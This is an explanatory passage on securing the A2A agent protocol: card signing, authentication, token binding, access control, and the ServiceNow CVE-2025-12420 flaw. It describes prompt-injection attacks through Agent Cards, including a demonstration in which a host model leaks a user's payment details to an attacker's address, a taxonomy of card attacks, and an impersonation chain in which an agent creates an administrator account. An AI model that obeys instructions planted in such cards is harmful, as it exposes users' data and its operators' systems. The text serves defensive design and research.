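A digital signature lets a reader detect changes to the card. The forwarder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, which is a problem for JSON because two programs can write the same object with different spacing or field order. For example, standard tools in Rust and Python order fields differently, according to the documentation of Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A.

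The forwarder therefore begins by putting the card into a canonical form, so that everyone who starts with the same card gets the same bytes. It removes the `signatures` field, because a signature cannot cover itself. It also removes fields that hold only a default value, such as an empty list of extensions. Required fields stay even if they are empty, and so do certain optional fields, such as `streaming`, if the publisher set them explicitly. RFC 8785, the standard for canonical JSON, then sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes how to write numbers and text. The freight card now begins like this:

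```text
{"capabilities":{"extendedAgentCard":true,"pushNotifications":true,"streaming":true},"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],
```

Next, the forwarder writes a protected header in the format of JSON Web Signature, which RFC 7515 defines:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "forwarder-2026-1",
  "jku": "https://forwarder.example/keys.json"
}
```

`alg` names the signing algorithm, and `typ` the type of object. `kid` is the key identifier, which distinguishes this key from the forwarder's others. The optional `jku` gives the address of a key set, a JSON document that contains the public keys. The forwarder converts the header and the canonical card to base64url, an encoding that uses only characters safe in web addresses, and joins them with a full stop:

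```text
signing input = BASE64URL(header) + "." + BASE64URL(canonical card)
```

It signs this string with its private key, then adds an entry to the card's `signatures` list with the encoded header in `protected` and the encoded signature in `signature`. The entry omits the card because the verifier can rebuild the canonical form from the card it received.

A client such as the manufacturer's purchasing agent verifies the card as follows:

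1. Take an entry from `signatures` and decode its header.
2. Reject the entry if its algorithm is not on the client's own list of allowed algorithms.
3. Use `kid` to find the public key, either in a store of trusted keys or in a key set from an address the client has already approved.
4. Remove `signatures` and the default values from the card, then canonicalize the rest.
5. Rebuild the signing input and check the signature against it.

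Suppose an attacker changes one letter in the card's address, from `forwarder.example` to `forwarden.example`, and registers the second name. ES256 first reduces the signing input to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any character changes. The old signature doesn't match the new hash, so verification fails, and the client should discard the card without contacting any address in it. If the attacker had only reordered the fields or added spaces, the canonical form would have been the same and verification would have succeeded.

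### Trusting the key

An attacker who can replace the card can also replace its signature. The attacker generates a new key pair, signs the altered card and points `jku` at a key set on their own server. The signature then verifies, so the client has to reject the key using information from outside the card.

The strongest arrangement for known partners is to exchange keys in advance. The forwarder could give the manufacturer its public key and the first access token when the two firms sign their contract. The purchasing agent would then accept only that key for the forwarder, whatever address appears in `jku`.

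A client without such a key could accept a key set only if it comes over HTTPS from the provider's own domain. This ties the card to the domain, but an intruder on the web server may be able to change both the card and the keys. Bernstein's documentation, for example, describes an agent orchestrator that serves its card and public keys from the same server, one path below the other. A client that fetched both for the first time after a break-in could not detect the substitution. A client that had stored the earlier key would notice the change, but would still have to find out whether the forwarder had made it.

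The client should never fetch a key set just because a card gives its address. An attacker could put an internal address in the card and make the client send a request to it, which is server-side request forgery.

*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, recommends a written trust policy that covers accepted issuers, the source of keys, allowed algorithms and revocation. When replacing a key, the publisher can temporarily sign cards with both the old and new keys so that clients can switch without interruption. After the switch, clients must stop accepting the old key, because every card it signed would otherwise still pass verification. The signature format that A2A requires includes no expiry date, so an attacker could serve an old, correctly signed card that points to an address the forwarder has since given up. Clients that remember the latest version they have seen can reject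 older ones.

Developers sometimes sign Agent Cards with sample keys from technical standards. The standards print these keys, including the private half, so that programmers can test their code, which means anyone can use them to forge a signature. Lumar's *A2A agent card* page describes an automated check for cards whose declared signing key matches one of these samples.

### What a signature proves, and whether to require one

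A valid signature proves that the card has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. If the client has good reason to link that key to the forwarder, the signature also proves that the card came from the forwarder. But a fraudster can sign a false card, so a signature doesn't prove that the agent has the skills it lists, that the description is free of instructions to other agents, or that the owner can be trusted with a customer's data.

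This matters for card shadowing, in which an attacker copies a legitimate agent's card and changes a few details, such as the address. Fu and colleagues describe copies with similar names and slightly altered skills. A client that checks for the forwarder's key will reject the copy. But a client searching for any freight agent has no particular key to check for, so the copy's own signature will pass verification.

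The A2A specification makes signing optional, and its advice to clients is not quite consistent. One passage recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. Another recommends verifying at least one signature before trusting a card, which would rule out trusting unsigned cards.

The best argument for requiring signatures is that a signature stays with the card when someone caches it, saves it to disk or passes it through a registry, while HTTPS authenticates a connection, as AG2's *card signing* guide points out. Signing and verification also take fairly little work, since the A2A project's Python and JavaScript libraries include functions for both. An optional signature offers little protection against tampering, because an attacker can delete the `signatures` field and present the card as unsigned. Ghumare considers verification by the client the most valuable single security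 measure for a team adopting A2A.

There are reasons not to require signatures on every card. If a client fetches the card directly from the forwarder's domain over HTTPS, it already knows which domain supplied the card, so a signature whose key comes from the same domain adds little. Someone also has to guard and replace the keys, and an error can cut off an honest partner. For example, a client that drops unrecognized fields before canonicalizing a card will reject a genuine card that contains a newer field. A universal requirement would also exclude many small publishers without excluding fraudsters, who can sign too.

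The manufacturer should require a signature on any card from a partner whose key it already holds, and on any card that arrives through a registry or another intermediary. When an unknown agent's card comes straight from the agent's own domain, the manufacturer learns too little from a signature to justify requiring one.

### Instructions hidden in a card

A card's text can cause harm even if every address in it is correct. The calling agent often gives the card to its language model to choose an agent for the task. Fu and colleagues show that a sample host agent from Google inserted the cards of all available agents into the model's own instructions, which puts strangers' text where the operator's text normally goes. They analyzed an older version of the A2A software, but developers may have copied the pattern.

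Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, demonstrates the consequence in a simulated hotel booking. A host agent collected the cards of remote agents in advance, and one card's description contained instructions. A user then asked the host to book a room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host gave its model the request, all the stored cards and a list of tools, including one for sending data to any web address. The model first sent the full booking details to the attacker's address, then delegated the booking as it should have, so the delegation looked ordinary.

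The attack worked because the host copied the card's text unchanged into the prompt, gave the model an unrestricted tool for web requests, and carried out the model's tool calls without checking their destination. Since the prompt held every stored card, a poisoned card could presumably affect a request meant for a different agent. A signature would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious publisher could have signed the card.

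Keysight reports one scenario and no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. The company also sells a testing product that includes this attack. Whatever the success rate, the host can limit outgoing requests to approved addresses, give the model a delegation tool instead of a general web tool, and keep the card's free text away from the model while the model has access to customers' data.

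### How many published cards are hostile

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for cards at 36.1 million registered domains taken from a public web crawl. They found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently labelled each card from its text alone, agreed on 300 of them and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card described a cryptocurrency agent and contained, in the middle of ordinary marketing text, an instruction for readers to make that agent their top recommendation.

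The labels describe what the cards contain, not how the agents behave. An agent's owner can still misuse the data it receives even if its card is labeled benign, and a suspicious label may only reflect exaggerated advertising. Finding one malicious card is also not enough to estimate how common such cards are.

A probe of registered domains misses a large part of A2A. It would miss agents on subdomains, such as `agents.forwarder.example`, unless the crawl's list included them separately. It also misses agents on private networks, cards that require a login, and cards that exist only in a registry. The validator required all the mandatory fields of version 1.0, so it would also discard many cards in the older format, which may be a significant loss. While building a public directory, Lane (2026) found that most of the cards he examined did not conform to the protocol (*Most Published Agent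 Cards Are Not Actually A2A*). The 310 cards are therefore a sample of openly published, well-formed cards and do not measure how widely firms use A2A.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort attacks through cards into ten types, which fall into three groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Attack | What the publisher does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Indirect injection | Writes instructions for the calling agent's model |
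| Influence selection | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated or unsupported claims to win the task |
| Influence selection | Evaluator manipulation | Asks an automated checker for a favourable verdict |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Advertises skills that differ from what the agent does |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless alone but are dangerous together |
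| Misrepresent capabilities | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or unusual characters |
| Evade detection | Context pollution | Surrounds instructions with long, irrelevant text |
| Evade detection | URL pivot | Disguises where an address leads |
| Evade detection | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory to confuse checks |

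### An automatic checker

The same researchers built SECCARD, which checks a card before the calling agent uses it. Its first layer confirms that the card has the required fields. One of the second layer's two parts applies fixed rules that check for signs such as invisible characters, private network addresses, phrases typical of instructions, and skills that don't match the description. These rules add up to a score. A card that scores 3 to 7 is classed as suspicious, and one that scores 8 or more as malicious.

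The other part uses a language model to judge the card. This judge has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can only make it return a wrong answer. Its input is a selection of fields, cut to 6 kilobytes. A calling agent that uses such a checker should give its own model only the text that the judge received, because an attacker could place instructions beyond the cut.

To test the judges, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered versions of each, one for each attack. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 60 benign cards, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. The researchers also had a language model write 260 hostile cards from scratch. The share of these that nine judges caught ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. All the judges had the same instructions throughout, so most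 of the difference came from the choice of model.

These figures measure the judges without the fixed rules. They don't measure whether the altered cards would have deceived a real calling agent. The attacks were also set in advance, but an attacker who knew which judge a firm used could revise a card until it passed.

### The effect of rare attacks

On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 labelled suspicious or malicious, a recall of 89.3%. It also flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards (5.0%), so 25 of its 39 flags were correct, a precision of 64.1%.

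Precision depends on how common bad cards are. In this sample, 9% of the cards counted as bad, mainly because the researchers included the suspicious ones. Suppose instead that one card in 1,000 is hostile and that the judge's error rates stay the same. Among 100,000 cards, 100 would be hostile and the judge would flag about 89 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 of the 99,900 honest cards. Precision would fall to about 1.8%, so a reviewer would have to examine roughly 57 flagged cards to find one hostile one. In general, where *p* is the share of hostile cards:

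```text
precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))
```

The table applies this formula to three of the judges that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested. The last two columns are projections from the judges' measured error rates.

| Judge | Recall | False positives | Precision on the real cards | If 1 in 100 is hostile | If 1 in 1,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
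| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% | about 15% | about 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% | about 54% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% | about 4% | about 0.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite looks best here because it flagged only two benign cards, but two errors are too few for a firm estimate. It also missed nearly a third of the attacks in the 60-card experiment.

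A firm that admits unknown agents automatically would therefore have to either reject every flagged card or have people review them. Rejecting them all would turn away thousands of honest agents for each hundred hostile ones. Reviewers would see almost nothing but false alarms and might stop looking closely. The judge would still be a useful filter. In the same example, it would reduce the share of hostile cards from one in 1,000 overall to about one in 9,000 among those that pass. But about 11 of the 100 hostile cards would get through, and just one could expose customers' payment details.

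### An allowlist of known partners

The manufacturer doesn't need to admit unknown agents. It may deal with only a dozen forwarders, and an employee can approve each one when the firms sign a contract. The employee would record the partner's domain, its public key and the addresses its agent uses. The purchasing agent would then send tasks only to those addresses, so it wouldn't have to judge from a card's wording whether to trust the firm behind it.

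An allowlist also lets the employee keep the card's prose away from the model by writing one line about each partner. The model can then choose a partner using only those lines, so no outsider's text influences the choice. The client software still reads the addresses and authentication schemes from the card.

However, this prevents the purchasing agent from discovering a cheaper forwarder by itself. Curated registries are a compromise, since somebody else does the vetting. But A2A has no standard registry, so the manufacturer would have to find out what each registry's operator checks.

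Approving a partner once isn't enough, because an attacker can later break into the partner's systems and change its card. The manufacturer should hold any new card that alters an address, an authentication scheme or a skill until an employee has confirmed the change with the partner through a separate channel. An automatic judge is more useful here than it would be if the manufacturer accepted cards from any agent, because there are fewer cards to check and so fewer false alarms. If the approved partners changed their cards 40 times a year, a false-positive rate of 5% would cause about two false alarms a year.

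## Authenticating the agent that calls

The manufacturer's purchasing agent uses an approved Agent Card to find where to send its requests. Anyone can read the card and send a request to `/a2a`, so the forwarder has to identify each caller before its agent looks up a contract rate or provides a quotation.

### What A2A fixes and what it leaves open

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the caller sends its credential with every request, normally in an HTTP header, and its identity is not included in the JSON-RPC body. The server must authenticate each request against the requirements declared in the server's Agent Card. Google's May 2025 version recommended returning HTTP 401 for a missing or invalid credential and 403 for a valid credential without the necessary permission.

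Some fields in the body that appear to identify the caller are unsafe for authentication because the caller can set them to any value. For example, `tenant` selects one of several agents behind a shared address, and `metadata` can hold anything. A server that relied on either to identify callers would let anyone impersonate another agent.

Both card fields that concern authentication, `securitySchemes` and `securityRequirements`, are optional. An agent that declares no requirements can therefore accept anonymous requests and still follow the rule. This suits a public service, but a team can also allow anonymous requests by accident if it forgets a field. A declaration in the card doesn't protect anything until somebody writes the code that rejects callers without a credential.

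If the card lists several alternatives, an attacker can pick the weakest. A forwarder that accepts either a client certificate or an API key from every partner gets only the protection of an API key. It can avoid this by recording which scheme each partner uses and refusing any other scheme from that partner.

### Why A2A has no authentication method of its own

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains that the project treats remote agents as ordinary HTTP applications so that firms can keep their existing security and identity systems. A gateway can check a header without parsing the JSON body, and the forwarder's developers can use a well-tested OAuth library.

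In *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*, the pseudonymous developer kt concludes that the A2A authentication chapter is deliberately thin, but objects that developers can leave out protections the specification only recommends. kt's examples include stolen bearer tokens, optional card signatures and messages with no place for the identity of the user behind a request. The server's owner also has to enforce any permissions for individual skills.

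kt illustrates the risk with an open-source adapter that turns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into an A2A server. One setting lets the agent edit files and run commands without asking a person. If its owner switches that on and puts no authentication in front of the server, anyone who can reach it can run commands on the machine.

No protocol text could have prevented that mistake, since a developer can ignore a requirement as easily as a recommendation. A2A could still have required short-lived tokens or tokens tied to a key, and conformance tests could then have caught servers without them. But fewer organizations would have participated, because a three-person haulage firm, for example, can store an API key but may not be able to run a certificate system.

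### How each scheme works

The specification defines five authentication schemes. HTTP authentication, which includes the `Bearer` header, determines only how the caller sends a credential. The other four differ in where the credential comes from and what it proves.

An API key is a long random string that the forwarder generates for one partner. The partner sends it with each request, and the forwarder looks it up. The forwarder should store only a hash of each key, so that a copy of its database doesn't contain working credentials. The current A2A specification allows an API key in a header, a cookie or the web address, although kt writes that A2A credentials always travel in headers. The address is a poor choice because servers and proxies routinely log addresses.

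OAuth 2.0 is a standard for issuing limited access tokens. Its client credentials flow is meant for programs that act without a person present:

1. When the firms sign their contract, the forwarder registers the purchasing agent and gives it an identifier and a secret.
2. The agent sends both to the forwarder's authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and names the scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server checks the secret and returns an access token that expires after a few minutes or hours.
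4. The agent sends that token to `/a2a` with each request, and repeats step 2 when the token is about to expire.

The long-lived secret therefore never reaches `/a2a` or its logs. The agent can also use a private key instead of the secret and sign a short statement with it in step 2. The authorization server then stores only the public key.

The card can supply the address for step 2. However, kt points out that an attacker who alters the card can direct the agent to a false authorization server, and the agent will then send its secret there. The manufacturer should take this address from the contract, or at least from a card whose signature it has checked.

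OpenID Connect adds user sign-in to OAuth. A person signs in with an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, and the provider issues an ID token that identifies the person. The card gives the address of a document that lists the provider's other addresses and its public keys. The ID token is intended for the application where the person signed in, so `/a2a` should require an access token issued for `/a2a`. This scheme is suitable when the forwarder needs a named employee for a request. A purchasing agent that reorders stock overnight has nobody to sign in, so client credentials suit it better.

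Mutual TLS authenticates the calling agent while the encrypted connection is being set up. The client presents a certificate, as the server does, and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key, which never leaves the client. The server checks the signature and the certificate's dates and issuer, then matches the certificate or the name in it to a partner.

A reverse proxy complicates certificate authentication because the encrypted connection ends at the proxy. The proxy has to verify the caller's certificate and pass its details to the program in a header. It must also delete any such header that arrives from outside. Certificates aren't secret, so a stranger could otherwise put a partner's certificate in the header without proving that they hold its private key.

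### Tokens that a thief cannot use alone

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so a copy from a log file works as well as the original. Two standards tie the token to a private key that the caller holds.

RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS. When the authorization server issues a token, it writes a hash of the caller's certificate into the token. The freight agent's server hashes the certificate on the current connection and compares the two hashes. Somebody who has only the token cannot open a connection with the right certificate, because that requires the certificate's private key.

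RFC 9449 defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which serves the same purpose without client certificates. The purchasing agent generates its own key pair, and the authorization server includes a hash of the public key in the access token. With each request, the agent sends a new proof signed with its private key. The proof contains the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The receiving server checks all of these and confirms that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

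The JSON-RPC binding weakens DPoP because a proof doesn't cover the request body, which holds the method name. An intruder who copied a token and a fresh proof, perhaps from a proxy's debugging log, could use the pair for either a harmless `GetTask` or a damaging `SendMessage`. The server should accept each proof for only a minute or so and remember its identifier so that it can reject reuse. With the HTTP+JSON binding, a copied proof would at least work for only one URL.

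Neither standard helps if an attacker takes over the purchasing agent, because the attacker can then have the agent sign requests, even if special hardware stops anyone from copying the key. They don't help against prompt injection either, since a misled agent still signs its requests correctly.

| Scheme | What a thief needs | How fast the forwarder can cut off access | Work for a small partner |
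|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key | At once, by deleting it | Store one string and replace it occasionally |
| OAuth client credentials | An access token until it expires, or the secret to obtain more | New tokens stop at once; existing ones may last until they expire | Add an OAuth library and protect a secret |
| OpenID Connect | An access token, or control of the user's sign-in | As for OAuth | Run or rent a login service and have a person sign in |
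| Mutual TLS | The private key | At once, if the server keeps a list of accepted certificates | Obtain certificates, install them and renew them in time |
| DPoP token | The token and the private key, or the token and an unused proof | As for OAuth | OAuth, plus a key and an accurate clock |
| Certificate-bound token | The token and the private key | As for OAuth, or by refusing the certificate | OAuth and mutual TLS together |

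The forwarder could use client credentials with five-minute tokens as its standard. It could reasonably also require DPoP from partners who can see contract rates, because DPoP needs a software library but no certificate authority. A very small firm might keep an API key that gives access only to public prices. Under any scheme, each partner needs its own credential, because the forwarder can't tell apart two partners who share one, or cut off one without the other.

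### Checking one token

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a JSON Web Token, a common format for access tokens that consists of a header, a set of fields and a signature. Decoded, its fields are:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.forwarder.example",
  "aud": "https://forwarder.example/a2a",
  "sub": "manufacturer-purchasing",
  "scope": "quotes.request quotes.read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500,
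  "cnf": {"jkt": "(hash of the agent's public key)"}
}
```

The first fields name the issuer, the audience (the service that should accept the token), the subject (here the agent) and its scopes. The next two give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. This token is valid for five minutes from 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. The last field ties the token to the agent's key.

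| Check | What the server does | What an attacker can do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verifies it with the issuer's public key, using only algorithms on the server's own list | Write a token with any subject and scopes |
| Issuer | Compares `iss` with the one issuer it trusts for partners | Use a token from another issuer whose keys the server also holds, such as the employees' login service |
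| Audience | Looks for its own address in `aud` | Reuse a token that the agent sent to a different service |
| Expiry | Compares `exp` with the current time | Use an old token from a log or backup |
| Scope | Finds the scope that the requested method needs | Request new quotations with a token that only permits reading them |
| Binding | Compares `cnf` with the key in the proof | Use a stolen token without the key |

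Developers may skip the audience check because ordinary use works without it. Suppose the forwarder's authorization server also issues tokens for a pallet-tracking service that another company runs. Each time the purchasing agent tracks a pallet, that company receives a valid token with the right issuer and signature. Without the audience check, the company could present the token at `/a2a` and request quotations as the manufacturer. A bound token would also prevent this, but only if the server receiving it checks the binding.

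As with signed Agent Cards, the issuer's keys have to come from a source the sender can't choose, such as the server's own configuration. A tolerance of 30 to 60 seconds on the expiry time prevents errors when two clocks disagree. Finally, the server looks up the subject in its list of partners and refuses any that an employee has suspended.

The caller's verified identity then has to reach the code that carries out the request. If the freight agent's rate tool takes the partner's name as an argument from the language model, a message that names another partner as its sender may lead the model to fill in the wrong name. The tool should take the name from the verified token, which the model can't change.

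### How token lifetime limits the damage

Suppose a thief copies an unbound token and can make 600 quotation requests an hour with it. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the thief can use the token for half its lifetime on average.

| Token lifetime | Longest misuse | Average misuse | Most requests | Tokens each partner fetches a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 50 | 288 |
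| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 600 | 24 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 14,400 | 1 |
| No expiry, theft noticed after 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 432,000 | 0 |

Short token lifetimes help even more when a thief finds the token long after it leaks. A token that leaks into a log at noon and expires at one is useless to someone who reads the log at six. But expiry makes little difference if the thief has the client secret or can watch the log as new tokens appear, because the thief can always get a fresh token.

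The token's lifetime also sets how long a dismissed partner keeps access if the server checks only the token's signature and fields. The forwarder can cut off access sooner by checking every token with the authorization server, but this adds a network request to each call. Looking up the partner in a local list, as above, avoids that request, and a dismissal takes effect at the partner's next call.

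Very short token lifetimes also cause problems. If the authorization server fails, partners with five-minute tokens lose access within five minutes. An update stream for a twenty-minute job will run past the token's expiry, so the team has to decide whether to close the stream then or let it finish. Closing it is safer, and the client can reconnect with a new token.

### The agent and the user it acts for

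The token above identifies the manufacturer's purchasing agent but not the employee who wanted the price. For an ordinary quotation, the forwarder may not need to know, since its contract is with the manufacturer. But if the agent could also accept a quotation worth €50,000, and only two of the manufacturer's employees may approve that much, the forwarder would need to know both which agent is calling and for whom.

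If the agent uses only its own token, the forwarder can't tell which employee made a request. The token also has to carry enough permission for the most senior employee. A junior employee could then ask the agent to accept the large quotation, and the forwarder would receive a request from an agent authorized to do so. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

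A developer may try to solve this by forwarding the employee's own token. Suppose Anna has signed in to the manufacturer's ordering system, and the agent passes her token to the forwarder. This causes several problems:

- The token's audience is the ordering system, so the forwarder has to reject it or drop the audience check.
- The forwarder, or anyone who breaks into its server, can use the token to act as Anna in the manufacturer's ordering system.
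- The token carries all the permissions that Anna has in that system, even if the task needs only one.
- The forwarder's log shows Anna but not the agent, so nobody can tell later whether she acted herself.
- The manufacturer can't cut off the agent without also cutting off Anna.

A token bound to a key would fail at the forwarder anyway, because the agent doesn't hold the key on Anna's device.

Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, replaces the forwarded token with a new one. The agent sends Anna's token to an authorization server, with a token of its own to prove which agent it is, and names the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs. The server decides whether this agent may act for Anna there. If so, it issues a token with fields like these:

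```json
{
  "aud": "https://forwarder.example/a2a",
  "sub": "anna@manufacturer.example",
  "act": {"sub": "manufacturer-purchasing"},
  "scope": "quotes.accept"
}
```

`sub` now identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The forwarder can require both an approved agent and an authorized employee, and its log will contain both. If the freight agent later exchanges this token for a new one to call a carrier's agent, the new token can list the purchasing agent inside `act` as an earlier participant. Of the agents listed, RFC 8693 allows the carrier to consider only the current one in access decisions; earlier ones are informational.

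The manufacturer and the forwarder need an additional agreement because the forwarder's authorization server has no record of the manufacturer's employees. kt suggests Identity Chaining, an OAuth method for this case. The manufacturer's authorization server issues a token addressed to the forwarder's authorization server, which checks it and issues its own token for `/a2a`. The forwarder still has to trust the manufacturer's identification of Anna, and the exchange doesn't prove that she wanted this particular purchase. An agent misled by injected text could still exchange her token, which is a reason to keep the scopes narrow.

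The freight agent may discover only partway through a task that it needs a user's permission. It can then move the task to A2A's "authentication required" state, and the purchasing agent can ask Anna for permission. Under the A2A specification, the resulting credential should go straight to the agent that needs it over a secure channel. If agents pass it along in their messages instead, each agent in the chain can read it. The specification advises firms that do this anyway to bind the credential to the agent that asked for it and encrypt it so only that agent can read it.

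### ServiceNow and CVE-2025-12420

ServiceNow sells software that large firms use to run internal services such as IT support. A flaw in its AI products shows what can happen when a server doesn't properly verify either identity. ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) confirms that someone without an account could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The entry lists the severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It doesn't explain the mechanism, but AppOmni, the security firm that found the flaw, does so in *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

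**Cause.** ServiceNow had added connection settings for outside AI agents, partly to support A2A. According to AppOmni, these settings contained one fixed secret, identical in every customer's system. They also linked each caller to a ServiceNow account using only an email address that the caller supplied in the request, with no second sign-in factor.

An attacker needed the shared secret, a user's email address, and a customer system with the affected settings active. ServiceNow's A2A interface required a login, but it converted its requests into the format of an older chatbot interface and put them in the same queue. The attack bypassed the A2A interface by sending the same kind of request directly to the chatbot interface, which had no login requirement at that level.

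An outsider could impersonate a user and start AI agents with that user's permissions. AppOmni posed as an administrator and started an example agent that ServiceNow shipped. The agent could create records in any table, so it created an account and gave it the administrator role. It sent a confirmation request before each step to an address the attacker couldn't read, but the attacker only had to wait a few seconds and send an approval under the same false identity.

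AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, according to its advisory as quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It replaced the secrets and removed the example agent. Customers who run the software themselves need Now Assist AI Agents 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 and Virtual Agent API 3.15.2 or 4.0.4, or later releases. AppOmni lists 5.0.24 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, while the MITRE entry lists 5.0.26. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in its January 2026 assessment.

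AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a ranking that is hard to check. Its technical explanation is detailed, though, and consistent with ServiceNow's shorter description. The root errors were ordinary. The system relied on a secret shared by every customer, which cannot identify a caller, and on an email address in the request body, which does not prove who sent the request. The AI agent made the consequences worse because it could create an administrator account from a one-sentence instruction. AppOmni reports that before it found a way to start agents, the same impersonation had allowed little more than sending a misleading message to support staff.

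For the forwarder, separate credentials for each partner would prevent the first error, and a signed token that names the user would prevent the second. AppOmni's main recommendation is to require a second factor when someone links an outside identity to an account, which would have stopped the impersonation even with the secret exposed. The failed confirmation step suggests that the agent should also ask the real user for approval through a separate sign-in, so that whoever made the request can't also approve it.

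### A comparison of A2A, CORAL and ACP

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A with two other agent protocols, CORAL and ACP. CORAL combines messaging between agents with blockchain payments. IBM's ACP had merged into A2A three months before the study appeared.

The researchers listed 14 kinds of weakness, including long-lived tokens, broad scopes, false Agent Cards and altered messages. They used a different method for each protocol. For CORAL, they attacked the official server with nine types of attack in each of 50 trials. For ACP, they built a simulation that checked only some message signatures, to imitate a careless installation. They rated A2A from published papers, including an earlier one of their own, without testing it.

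| Protocol | Evidence | Confirmed weaknesses | Partial weaknesses | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Published papers | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| ACP | Simulation and published papers | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| CORAL | Attacks on the official server, and analysis | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The score counts each confirmed weakness as one and each partial weakness as a half. It can't support a ranking, because "confirmed" means a successful attack in some cases and a judgement based on reading in others. The counts are also doubtful, because the score for CORAL uses five confirmed and four partial weaknesses, while the study's detailed table marks four as vulnerable, seven as theoretical and three as mitigated.

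The tests of CORAL are more informative than the ACP simulation, which failed to detect altered and replayed messages but mostly confirms that signatures don't help a server that doesn't check them. In all 50 trials, the CORAL server opened an event stream to a client that had a valid session identifier but the wrong key. It also accepted an invented agent name in every trial, so an outsider who learned a session identifier could read the session's traffic. Improving the protocol's text wouldn't fix this, because the server asked for a credential and then didn't check it. CORAL did reject every forged or replayed message, and it kept each session's data separate.

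Louck and colleagues interpret the merger of ACP and A2A as an admission that both had gaps. Their evidence doesn't establish that, since the overlap between the two standards is a good reason to merge them even without gaps.

The A2A ratings are based on papers that predate version 1.0. The table compares the papers' criticisms about authentication and access with the current text. The first row is based on *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents.

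| Criticism of A2A in the study | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Weak separation between callers | Requires an access check on every operation, limited to what the caller may see |
| Broad scopes | Lets each skill list its own security requirements, but leaves enforcement to the server |
| Unsigned Agent Cards | Defines signatures but keeps them optional |
| Long-lived tokens | Sets no maximum lifetime in its authentication chapter |
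| No second check for sensitive actions | Lets a task pause for authorization, but doesn't list actions that need it |
| No signature on each message | Still has no signature field in its message format |

The access check in the first row is the strongest of these answers because the specification requires it. Long-lived tokens remain a fair criticism, but the forwarder can address them in its own authorization server without a change to the protocol. The lack of message signatures matters more when an intermediary decrypts the messages and passes them on, because it could alter a price or a delivery date without either firm's software detecting the change. When two firms connect directly, HTTPS already detects changes in transit.

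## Limiting what an authenticated agent can read and spend

Suppose the manufacturer and a rival are both partners of the forwarder, and both ship goods from Rotterdam to Milan. Each firm's agent has a valid token with the scopes `quotes.request` and `quotes.read`. If the rival's agent asks for task `t-7`, which holds the manufacturer's quotation, its token passes every check. The token identifies the caller and shows that it may read quotations, but not which ones, so the server has to compare the caller with the task's owner.

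The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an authorization check on every operation, but lets each agent's developers draw the access boundaries around a user, a role, a project or an organization. The forwarder would probably draw them around each partner firm, so that the manufacturer's purchasing and warehouse agents can follow each other's tasks.

### The rules for reading and changing tasks

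A server must return only the tasks that the caller may see. A task can contain the whole conversation as well as the price, so a single unfiltered method would expose everything the rival wants. The forwarder can enforce this by storing the owner, taken from the verified token, when it creates a task. It then looks up tasks by identifier and owner together:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks
WHERE id = :task_id AND owner = :partner_from_token
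```

If the stored owner is missing, the query finds nothing, which is the safe result. A2A's Java library documentation likewise warns against policies that allow access when the owner is unknown. That library's ownership checks are optional, and according to A2A's *Security Guide*, the .NET library has none, so installing an official library isn't enough to separate the forwarder's partners.

Knowing a task's identifier must not give a caller access to the task. Identifiers spread easily because the HTTP+JSON binding puts them in the URL, where proxies log them. Random identifiers can't replace the ownership check, but they are still worth using because sequential ones let a caller who receives `t-7` guess that `t-6` exists.

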